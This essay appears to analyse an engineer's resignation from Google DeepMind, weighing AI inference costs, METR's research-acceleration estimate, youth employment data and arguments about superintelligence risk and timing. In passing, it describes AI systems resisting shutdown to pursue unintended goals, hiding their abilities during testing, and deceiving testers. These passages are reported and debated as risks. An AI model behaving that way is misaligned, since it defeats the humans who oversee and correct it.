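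Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI performance had fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the decline came from sources other than chips, such as small models that match older large ones, better software and competition. If so, AI would keep getting much cheaper even if chips stopped improving, and O'Callahan's team mattered less than his email might suggest. But gains from chips multiply the gains from software, so if better software makes an answer five times cheaper and a better chip halves the remaining cost, the answer is ten times cheaper.

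Chips also determine how much AI the world can run at once, and here their design seems to matter more. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combined this index with data on chip sales and estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by arithmetic alone. Newer chips account for much of the difference, because their memory and connections have improved more than their arithmetic.

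Google's own chips are part of this growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the chips were also more powerful.

### Rebound and delay

A chip that halves the cost of a token may lead people to use so much more AI that they spend more in total, which economists call a rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If a new chip produces twice as many tokens as the old one at the same cost, and customers then want three times as many tokens, the company needs one and a half times as many chips as before.

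AI use has been growing quickly enough to make such a rebound likely. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The growth in tokens is weaker evidence of a rebound than it looks, because people also use more AI when it becomes more capable, and Google produces many tokens for summaries that appear in its search results whether or not users request them. The figures also show little about the size of the models involved. Small models need fewer chips for each token, which partly explains how usage has grown faster than capacity.

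If demand does outrun supply, Epoch AI expects the price of using the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced users' quotas at busy times. In a shortage, customers are waiting for every chip a company can install, so more efficient chips will mostly increase the amount of AI in use. So O'Callahan was probably right to see his team's goal as more AI, and not just a smaller electricity bill. But a shortage also affects people with little money first, which strengthens Manyika's argument that cheap AI widens access.

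Engineers commonly take two to four years to design a new chip, simulate it, have a factory make samples, correct the faults and order large numbers. Google got its first TPU from design to data centre in about fifteen months, but that chip was much simpler than today's. Unless O'Callahan's team had nearly finished its chip when he left, it would not reach many users before 2028.

This is a problem for his claim that the team's goal was not good for people at present, because the chip could hardly affect them yet. He probably meant that people are already struggling to keep up and that a few years won't be enough for them to recover. That forecast has to account for what will happen in the meantime. Even at the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for older abilities, what AI can do today would become about 22 times cheaper in two years, whether or not his team succeeded.

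### From cheap inference to faster research

Cheaper and faster inference can also make AI improve faster, for example through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that laboratories now use. A company can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but the model has to finish at least some of them before it can learn from them. If each attempt takes three and a half hours, as in the example above, a hundred consecutive rounds take about two weeks. A chip with half the latency cuts that to about one week, and a cheaper chip allows more attempts in each round.

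Cheap tokens also let models reason for longer. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and their answers tend to improve when they write more. On three measures of AI progress, Epoch AI found that these reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as others. On a fourth, it found no acceleration. Heavier spending on inference, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so the group could not tell which was responsible. *The Price of Progress* links about half of the measured progress on one science benchmark to higher spending on inference.

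Agents use far more tokens than conversations do. *AgentX*, by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that long tasks run by agents now dominate commercial inference. The number of agents that can run depends partly on price. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models.

Some of these agents already do AI research. The work that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. If agents write the code and run the experiments for the next model, cheaper inference lets a laboratory do more research for the same money. The laboratory could then use the better model to do still more research. But the experiments also need chips, so twice as much coding doesn't bring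 twice as much progress.

The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

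The estimate depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the same data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it let the company redact confidential information from the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the conclusion.

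*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative judgement that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear right answers, and progress on vaguer work may be slower.

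O'Callahan cannot have relied on these findings, which METR published six weeks after he resigned, but they support his belief that AI is moving very fast. They also make it more plausible that a cheaper chip would speed up research as well as spread existing AI more widely. But none of the figures isolates the effect of price. A frontier lab that pays its researchers very well will probably use as much AI assistance as its chips allow, so the number and efficiency of its chips may matter more than the cost of each token.

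### Young people looking for work

If AI is spreading too fast for people to adapt, it makes sense to look for harm among young workers. They often start with routine tasks that AI can do, and companies can stop hiring much more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the United States in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Exposure means how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. The gap is large for the people affected, but it covers a narrow age group in some occupations. As the title indicates, they did not find that AI was displacing workers generally.

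Similarly, the Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that since late 2022, French employers have reduced permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in total employment.

Hiring can fall a good deal before it noticeably changes the size of a workforce, which may be why the French result looks contradictory. If a company with 100 employees hires four young people in a year instead of five, it ends the year with 99 employees instead of 100. Its workforce is only 1% smaller than it would have been, although it hired 20% fewer young people. Most employees aged 22 to 25 were hired recently, so a fall in hiring reduces employment in that age group much sooner.

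Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers had also reduced their hiring of young people for jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could explain a decline in hiring for jobs with either high or low exposure, whereas AI could not easily explain why a restaurant or a building firm hires fewer people.

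The three results can all be true. A general slowdown may have reduced youth hiring in every country, and AI may have reduced it somewhat further in exposed occupations in some of them. The American and French researchers both compared more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, which removes the effect of a slowdown that hits every job equally, but not the effect of causes other than AI that hit exposed jobs harder. For example, software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI.

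Manyika's point about the timing of the American decline applies to France too. If the French decline began in late 2022, something other than AI probably started it, because few employers could have reorganised their hiring within weeks of ChatGPT's release. AI may still have deepened the decline later, when the models were much better and cheaper.

Even a temporary drop in hiring can do lasting harm. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed Canadian men who left college during downturns and found that their earnings took about ten years to recover. AI may not have the same effect, since a recession ends and AI will presumably keep improving. But the study shows how people can be worse off for years because a change arrived as they were looking for their first job, even if the economy as a whole absorbs it.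 This harm comes from the speed of change, so it fits O'Callahan's complaint better than a forecast of mass unemployment does.

### Time saved and wider access

Scientists are among the people who ought to benefit from AI now. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 of them in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about 15 per cent of a 45-hour week.

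The study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, so two of the three organisations behind it sell or build AI. It also relied on the scientists' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

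About 41 per cent of the scientists surveyed said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk. AI had made it easier to come up with hypotheses, but many laboratories could not test them any faster. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing and checking, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect.

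So cheaper inference alone would probably do little for these scientists. A biologist whose laboratory can test ten ideas a month gains little from a chip that lets a model suggest two hundred instead of one hundred. The chip would help more in fields where a computer can also do the testing. Epoch AI found that a quarter of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) from August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 per cent in April. In 6 per cent of them, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

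For people outside well-funded institutions, price matters more. A student or a small clinic may be unable to afford the best models, and cheaper inference lets a company offer stronger ones for free. Lower latency also helps, for instance by making live translation quick enough for ordinary conversation. Stewart reports that the share of people who use AI almost every day has more than doubled. This shows that people find AI useful or hard to avoid, but not that they are better off. Someone may use it daily because an employer requires it or because everyone else in their class does.

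Access to AI is widening even without Google's next chip. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Anyone with such a card can run them without paying a company for each answer. Many people have only a phone and depend on models in data centres, so a cheaper chip would help them more than it would help people with powerful computers.

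### How well O'Callahan's judgement holds up

The evidence supports O'Callahan most strongly on pace, since hardly any institution changes as quickly as the price of AI or the capacity to run agents. The American and French employment studies give some support to his view that this pace is already harming people, and they identify a group that has had little time to adapt.

The lack of any general fall in employment counts against him, as do the Canadian results and the hours that scientists believe they save. Epoch AI's polls of American adults found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share who had experienced a cyber incident, although more capable models had come out in the meantime. Three months is a short time and a poll would miss a small increase, but someone who believed that AI was already doing widespread damage might have expected a detectable one.

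All of these studies measure the effects of AI in general, during years in which models became cheaper, faster, more capable and better known all at once. This limitation matters a great deal for a chip designer because the studies don't isolate the effects of cost and latency, which O'Callahan's claim was about. Young programmers may be losing work because models have become good enough to replace them, in which case a lower price would change little. Or many employers may be holding back because agents are still too expensive, in which case a much cheaper chip could cause many job losses that can't be predicted from today's figures.

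AI companies are in the best position to investigate whether cheaper and faster AI is good for people now. When a company cuts a model's price without changing the model itself, it can see which customers use more of it and for what. If it shared those records with economists, they could check whether the same customers then hired fewer people, produced more, or both. They would also need to find out how long the people who were not hired took to get other work. O'Callahan thinks AI is going too fast for people, and whether he is right depends as much on how quickly people can recover as on how quickly the technology changes. The employment studies have begun to count the missing jobs, but they do not yet show what happened to the young people who would have filled them. Surveys of AI users also leave out people harmed by AI who have never used it.

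O'Callahan's judgement about AI's present effects seems reasonable but unproven. The case for harm is strong enough that an engineer could decline to add to it without being alarmist, but a colleague could reasonably look at the same figures and keep working on the chip. That colleague would have to rely on benefits that are also partly unmeasured, and on the hope that schools, employers and governments will use the two or three years before the chip arrives to prepare for it.

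## Whether an uncertain risk makes the pursuit of superintelligence irresponsible

Employment figures have little bearing on O'Callahan's argument from future risk. That argument also needs two steps that he left unstated: that the loss would be permanent, and that waiting would help. With these added, it goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence built in the near future might cause doom.
2. Nobody knows how likely that is, and nobody can rule out that it is quite likely.
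3. Doom would cost people everything, and nobody could reverse it.
4. People can wait, and if they use the time well, waiting makes doom less likely.
5. It is irresponsible to take a risk of this kind when waiting would reduce it.
6. So it is probably irresponsible to pursue superintelligence in the near future.

Many people who want to build superintelligence accept that it might cause doom, that nobody knows the odds and that the loss would be permanent. Hassabis accepts nearly all of this. They disagree with O'Callahan about whether to wait, so his argument depends most on the claim that waiting helps. If a delay barely reduced the risk, or caused more deaths than it prevented, a duty to protect people would not require one. Whether companies and governments could agree on a delay is a separate question from whether they ought to want one.

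### Between near-certain doom and negligible risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have worked on AI's dangers for many years, think human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that developers don't write a model's goals into it. Training adjusts the parameters until the model behaves well on the examples, but many different goals could produce that behaviour, so a superintelligence would probably pursue something its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, which gives the system a reason to push people aside. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

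Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

O'Callahan took the book seriously enough to leave a copy in a reading area at Google DeepMind in late 2025, hoping it would help, "even just a tiny bit". But near certainty requires every step of the argument to hold. If there are four steps, and someone is 80 per cent sure of each one given the steps before it, that person should put the chance of doom by this route at about 41 per cent, which is terrifying but far from certain. *The Problem*, which also argues for alarm, stresses how many scientists have issued warnings. Their number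 is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they are nearly certain of doom, since someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can sign the same warning as someone who puts it at 95 per cent.

Sceptics reject the alarm to varying degrees. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, SE Gyges calls AI roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. Gyges would manage its risks like those of other sciences, without a long or permanent ban. O'Callahan could accept much of this. He doesn't think doom is certain either, and biologists have sometimes suspended their own experiments. In 1974, for example, leading researchers called for a halt to some kinds of genetic engineering until they had discussed the hazards. O'Callahan disagrees more sharply with people who think the risk is too small or too speculative to act on.

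His September 2026 statement is consistent with any probability of doom below 100 per cent. It is compatible with his November 2025 post, in which he expected disaster, because that disaster also included mass unemployment and human irrelevance. Jobs seem to have been a major concern in the earlier post. He had just spent three weeks visiting DeepMind's offices, ready to attack the argument that AGI would complement workers, and found that nobody really made it. Most of the colleagues he talked to expected AGI to devastate paid employment. Someone who gave a 15 per cent chance to doom, and a 45 per cent chance to mass unemployment or irrelevance without doom, would expect a disaster and still be quite unsure about extinction.

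O'Callahan's post of July 2026 fits this reading. In it, he asked people who want to "win the AI race" what experience they had of controlling something vastly more intelligent than themselves. The question expresses doubt about control but doesn't predict the outcome. There is therefore no clear sign that he grew more hopeful. However, he gave no numbers in any of these statements, so his view could easily have changed moderately without it showing.

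### What the insiders' numbers rest on

Other insiders have given numerical estimates of the risk. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, wrote that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such responses more shocking than the resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers give odds of 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, has given odds of 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told the magazine only that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing.

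Ibrahim's caution is fair, because nobody can get these figures from a tested model or from past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Hubinger knows a great deal about how present systems misbehave, but he has never observed a superintelligence. Researchers in this field also read the same papers and talk to one another, so five estimates of 10 per cent are much weaker evidence than five independent measurements. Insiders have also raised false alarms before. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

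The estimates also measure different things. Some cover only extinction, others cover any catastrophe, and some don't specify a time period. Each combines a guess about the technology with a guess about what people will do. If Hubinger expects governments to step in, for instance, his figure is lower than the risk without intervention. O'Callahan's argument depends on the difference between the risk if companies pursue superintelligence soon and the risk if they wait, which a single probability of doom doesn't show.

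Still, a well-informed person's rough estimate should carry some weight. An engineer who thought a new bridge had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing would not open it, even if the estimate was crude. O'Callahan's tour of DeepMind's offices also supports taking the risk seriously. He didn't think he had met a single colleague who was strongly confident that they would avoid disasters and be glad to have built AGI. The most relaxed were those who expected AGI to take a long time, which suggests that they were calm because they thought it was far off, not because they trusted the safety methods.

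### How small a risk deserves attention

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to justify concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible. He reasons that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so anyone reasonably uncertain should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that it arrives within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even slower progress could gradually deprive people of their influence. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions, because people should not neglect credible near-term risks of this size.

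An AI researcher commenting as fergusq objected on 9 January 2026 that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade, and that only evidence could change that estimate. In fergusq's view, current language models are not such evidence, because they cannot assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that has already brought surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts think it could be close.

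In response, fergusq quoted Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do. The field seemed to be moving fast, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. But Lovelace's example doesn't refute a claim about a 1 per cent chance. She could have been 99 per cent sure that progress would stall, and right, and it would still have been wise to allow for the chance that it wouldn't. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up makes fergusq's low starting estimate harder to defend, though it is only indirect evidence about superintelligence.

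Another commenter put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million, and did not think it urgent. Among eight billion people, that is 800 expected deaths. Hubinger's estimate is more than a million times higher, a difference too large for careful arithmetic later to make up. Someone who is confident of the lower figure has little reason to accept O'Callahan's conclusion. But justifying so low a figure takes a great deal of knowledge, which people who call the subject too speculative can hardly claim to have.

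Chappell's conclusion is also much weaker than O'Callahan's. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) defends a similar principle, that the greater the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies easily justifies paying for research, which is cheap by comparison. Giving up superintelligence for some years could be a much greater sacrifice, so the decision not to build it needs an argument beyond the one for investigating the risk.

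### The ethics of risking everything

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, offers such an argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, since the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four.

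Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He notes that nobody has a reliable probability of disaster for the model, that the possible benefit and loss are both vastly greater than in the taxi, and that the driver at least asks permission. He thinks each difference increases Altman's obligation to hold back. The lack of permission does, but the other two are less clear. An unknown probability may be far below 1 per cent, as it surely was for GPT-5, and the benefits of a powerful AI might include cures for people who are dying now.

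He accepts that people cannot eliminate risk. He thinks a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, deserves serious weight, although he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept, and set his own at 2 per cent because he hopes AI will protect people from other dangers. Häggström declines to name a figure, but puts his limit far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

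He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or just under half. The risks are not independent, because similar models tend to fail in similar ways and surviving one release is some evidence about the next, but limiting the risk of each release still doesn't limit the total risk of the series.

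Häggström's most useful addition to O'Callahan's argument is a rule that, when nobody knows how large the risk is, developers must show convincingly that it is small before they release a model. He thinks they can't do this at present because no finite set of tests covers everything a model may encounter, a capable model may hide its abilities during testing, and testers have to use the model before they know it is safe to use. The rule is much more reasonable for a product that might kill everyone, including people who never bought it, than for new products in general. It would be far too strict as a general rule, since hardly any company can prove that nothing will go wrong.

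### The lives that waiting would cost

Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, but in 2026 he argued against waiting long to build it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that pursued the right goals might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and the danger of going without it.

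In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to a third.

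This compares launching now with never launching, but O'Callahan objected only to launching in the near future. Suppose that waiting ten years cuts the risk of extinction from 12 per cent to 10. Among eight billion people, that saves 160 million expected lives. If superintelligence would otherwise have saved 16 million lives a year during those ten years, the delay loses as many lives as it saves. If it would have saved more than that, the delay causes a net loss of life.

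| Cut in extinction risk from a ten-year delay | Expected lives protected | Lives a year that earlier AI must save to break even | Share of all present deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 40 million | 4 million | 6% |
| 2 points | 160 million | 16 million | 26% |
| 5 points | 400 million | 40 million | 65% |
| 7.75 points | 620 million | 62 million | 100% |

Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so even a cure for every cancer would not by itself outweigh a cut of two percentage points in the risk. But if superintelligence could prevent every death, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk by almost 0.8 points to be worthwhile.

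Delaying superintelligence by ten years would push back every cure it finds by ten years, even if each cure then needed five years of clinical trials to reach patients. The delay would cause fewer deaths if doctors could find some of those cures without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of today's AI.

The break-even point also depends on whether one counts lives or years of life. At present lifespans, someone killed by extinction loses 40 years on average, while a patient cured in old age may gain 15, so the break-even point for a two-point cut in extinction risk rises from 16 million lives a year to about 43 million. If superintelligence reversed ageing, however, both people could gain centuries, and the break-even point would return to roughly 16 million.

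Bostrom's fuller model assumes that people die at a constant rate until superintelligence arrives, and that safety research gradually reduces the risk of launching it. It follows that waiting another year increases life expectancy as long as

fall in the risk over the year > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

where P is the risk of catastrophe at launch, m₀ is the share of people who die each year before superintelligence, and m₁ is the share who die each year after a successful launch. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it nearly useless, so the longest delays come in between. Valuing the near future more than the distant future generally lengthens the wait, while expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. Under many settings he would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before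 deploying it fully.

The best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. If people have an average of 40 years left and die at a constant rate, that rate is 2.5 per cent a year, or 200 million deaths among eight billion people. The real figure is 62 million, because most people are still far from old age. If launching carries a 20 per cent risk that safety research reduces by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months at the 2.5 per cent death rate and roughly a decade at the real one. So if Bostrom's model uses the higher rate, as his figure of 40 years suggests, it considerably overstates the harm of short delays. But if the risk starts below about 6 per cent and falls just as slowly, launching at once is best by the same calculation, even at the real death rate.

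Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, and fergusq doubts that it reduces it at all, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. If that were true, waiting would gain nothing, which would weaken O'Callahan's argument more than any doubt about the odds of doom. But it seems too pessimistic, because researchers can study present models, which they have already found deceiving their testers. Bostrom's plan to pause at the threshold of superintelligence would give them a better system to study, but only if the companies racing to that point were then willing to stop.

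*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of making AI more capable, which stops during a pause, from the danger of existing systems, which continues because they remain in use. In this model, a month of safety research is worth more when most of the danger is still to come. Current systems are much less dangerous than what might follow them, so this favours a pause before superintelligence more than one after it.

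### When future generations count

Bostrom counted only people alive today. Häggström cites an older estimate by Bostrom that 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) people might yet live on Earth. If their lives count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by two percentage points protects 200 trillion expected lives. A superintelligence that prevented every death for ten years would save 620 million, so the delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by a few millionths of a percentage point.

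Häggström is cautious about such calculations, partly because they can make almost any action look compulsory if it has the slightest chance of affecting the distant future. That problem is less serious for a two-percentage-point cut in risk. But he thinks bringing future people into the argument is impractical and unnecessary, since the threat to people alive now is reason enough to act.

Counting future generations doesn't always favour delay. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end humanity, and superintelligence might prevent both. If such dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, waiting ten years adds about two percentage points of risk, which cancels the gain from delay in the example. At 0.02 per cent a year, the added risk cancels only a tenth of that gain. Ordinary deaths hardly matter in this calculation, which depends mainly on whether AI is more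 likely to end humanity than all the dangers it might prevent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving future people out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He finds this strange in someone who did so much to establish their importance, and accuses him of preparing an excuse, because Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom was open about the paper's limits when he posted it online, warning readers not to fixate on the numbers and saying that other important factors would affect the best timeline overall. Someone replied in the discussion of the paper that voters and governments usually give little weight to people in future millennia anyway. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

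### Consent and the chance to learn

Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, who chooses whether to have the operation, most people affected by superintelligence have no choice about it. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would do wrong even if the odds were excellent, so consent can matter apart from how many lives are saved or lost. Häggström asks for democratic approval and, in his reply to Bostrom, for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because giving each person a veto would prohibit almost any large project.

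He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, and an elderly or gravely ill person might well accept more risk than a healthy parent of young children. Such differences make it harder to justify letting a few executives choose for everybody. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks.

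A supporter of early launch could answer that dying patients haven't consented to a delay either. Most people, however, see a difference between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to rescue them from an old one. A government that banned superintelligence would go further and stop others from attempting a rescue. But governments already do this when they keep an untested drug off the market, and they usually accept that some patients will die before the trials end. The comparison supports waiting for evidence much more than it supports an indefinite ban.

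Irreversibility is another reason to wait, because people who delay superintelligence can still build it later. Suppose they think the risk of doom from AI is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 38 per cent. If they launch now, they take an average risk of 20 per cent. If they first find out which figure is right, and launch only if it is 2 per cent, their risk falls to 1 per cent, even if no safety research has made the system safer. O'Callahan was therefore right to treat uncertainty about the size of the risk as a reason for alarm, if people can learn more by waiting.

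Waiting to learn more about the risk also does irreversible harm, because patients die in the meantime. The knowledge is most valuable if it lets researchers tell a 2 per cent risk from a 38 per cent one within a few years. They would need tests that a deceptive model could not pass, and Häggström thinks nobody has such tests.

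## Whether to stay in a frontier lab or leave

Someone can think it irresponsible to pursue superintelligence soon and still work for a company that pursues it. In November 2025, O'Callahan already expected AI to be disastrous, but he stayed at Google DeepMind for another ten months. He had explained on his blog why he was staying, so readers can compare those reasons with the ones he gave for leaving.

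### Three weeks of conversations

O'Callahan published the post on 10 November 2025, just after a three-week tour of DeepMind's offices around the world. He had wanted to talk to a variety of people about the threats from AI, partly to make them think and partly to test his own opinions. He expected these conversations to be "painful and prickly" but found them surprisingly easy. Most people seemed ready to talk, and he thought some might even be relieved.

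O'Callahan's colleagues mostly believed that the industry was moving quickly towards AGI. They generally doubted that AGI would do more good than harm, but they felt it was coming anyway. He summarized their reasoning as "if we don't do it, someone else will, and we'll probably do it better". This combines the claim that refusing to do the work achieves nothing with the claim that the work goes better if conscientious people do it.

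Yet nobody O'Callahan met raised the subject before he did. He suggested that the strongest opponents of AI might already have left DeepMind, and had heard that this was partly true. He also thought that such beliefs fade into the background of daily life, where it is tempting to ignore them.

O'Callahan asked several people whether Google would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat. Nobody really knew, but some said they would quit if it did. He found it interesting that they drew a firmer line there than at threats to human existence. One explanation is that an erotic chatbot launches on a particular day, which gives employees an occasion to resign, while the danger from AI grows in small steps, none of which is obviously the one to resign over.

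These are one man's impressions of conversations he started himself. People may have played down their enthusiasm in front of a visibly worried colleague, and he did not say how many he spoke to. But he looked for arguments on the other side and reported finding hardly any, which makes it less likely that he heard only what he wanted to hear.

The post suggests three options for worried employees. They could talk about AI much more often, so everyone would know which colleagues were enthusiastic and which were only trying to limit the damage. They could push for strong regulation, or at least weaken Google's resistance to it. Or they could resign, which O'Callahan considered "almost every day".

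He decided to stay for now because his work seemed far removed from AI's capabilities and would add to AI capacity only slowly, but he said he would have to keep reassessing whether he was doing more good than harm.

O'Callahan clearly valued his influence on colleagues, though he did not list it among his reasons for staying. He closed with a passage from the Book of Esther, in which a Jewish queen of Persia learns of a plot to kill her people. Her cousin Mordecai tells her that if she stays silent, help will come from somewhere else but she and her family will die, and that she may have become queen for just such a time. Esther stays at court and speaks to the king. For an employee of a frontier lab, the passage is a reason to use the position while he has it. O'Callahan admitted that he had recently failed to do so. At a social event, he almost had a chance to talk to Koray Kavukcuoglu,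 then in charge of DeepMind's generative AI, but was "too much of a coward".

### What had changed by September

The goal O'Callahan gave in his resignation email may describe the same project he had defended in November, because a chip that makes AI much cheaper also increases AI capacity, the amount of AI a company can run. If so, his work changed less than his opinion of it, since he first treated extra capacity as a fairly harmless effect of the work and later as the main objection to it.

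He may instead have moved to another team, or the project may have become more ambitious. The November post does not mention chips or latency, so both are possible.

His second reason for staying was that the work would take a long time to have an effect. Ten months later the chip was presumably closer, but if it was still years away, that reason still had some force unless O'Callahan had also decided that a few years was no longer a long time. The rapid progress of AI in 2026 could have persuaded him. In July he wrote that he and other signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" really did believe things were so serious, and that "it is disturbing".

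The passages of the email that 凤凰网 translates do not mention influence. He was evidently still trying to use his influence in July, when he signed the letter as an employee. Perhaps he later concluded that his conversations were changing very little, or that resigning would make a stronger impression on the same colleagues. He told everyone where he stood in his farewell email, which is what he had wanted people to do in November, but he has not said that this is why he left.

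O'Callahan's public statements show that he changed his conclusion and, at least in emphasis, his judgment of cheaper AI. They don't point to any single event that prompted his resignation, and his religious reasoning stayed much the same.

### George the chemist and the hundred bandits

Philosophers have long argued about the excuse that O'Callahan heard from his colleagues. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously.

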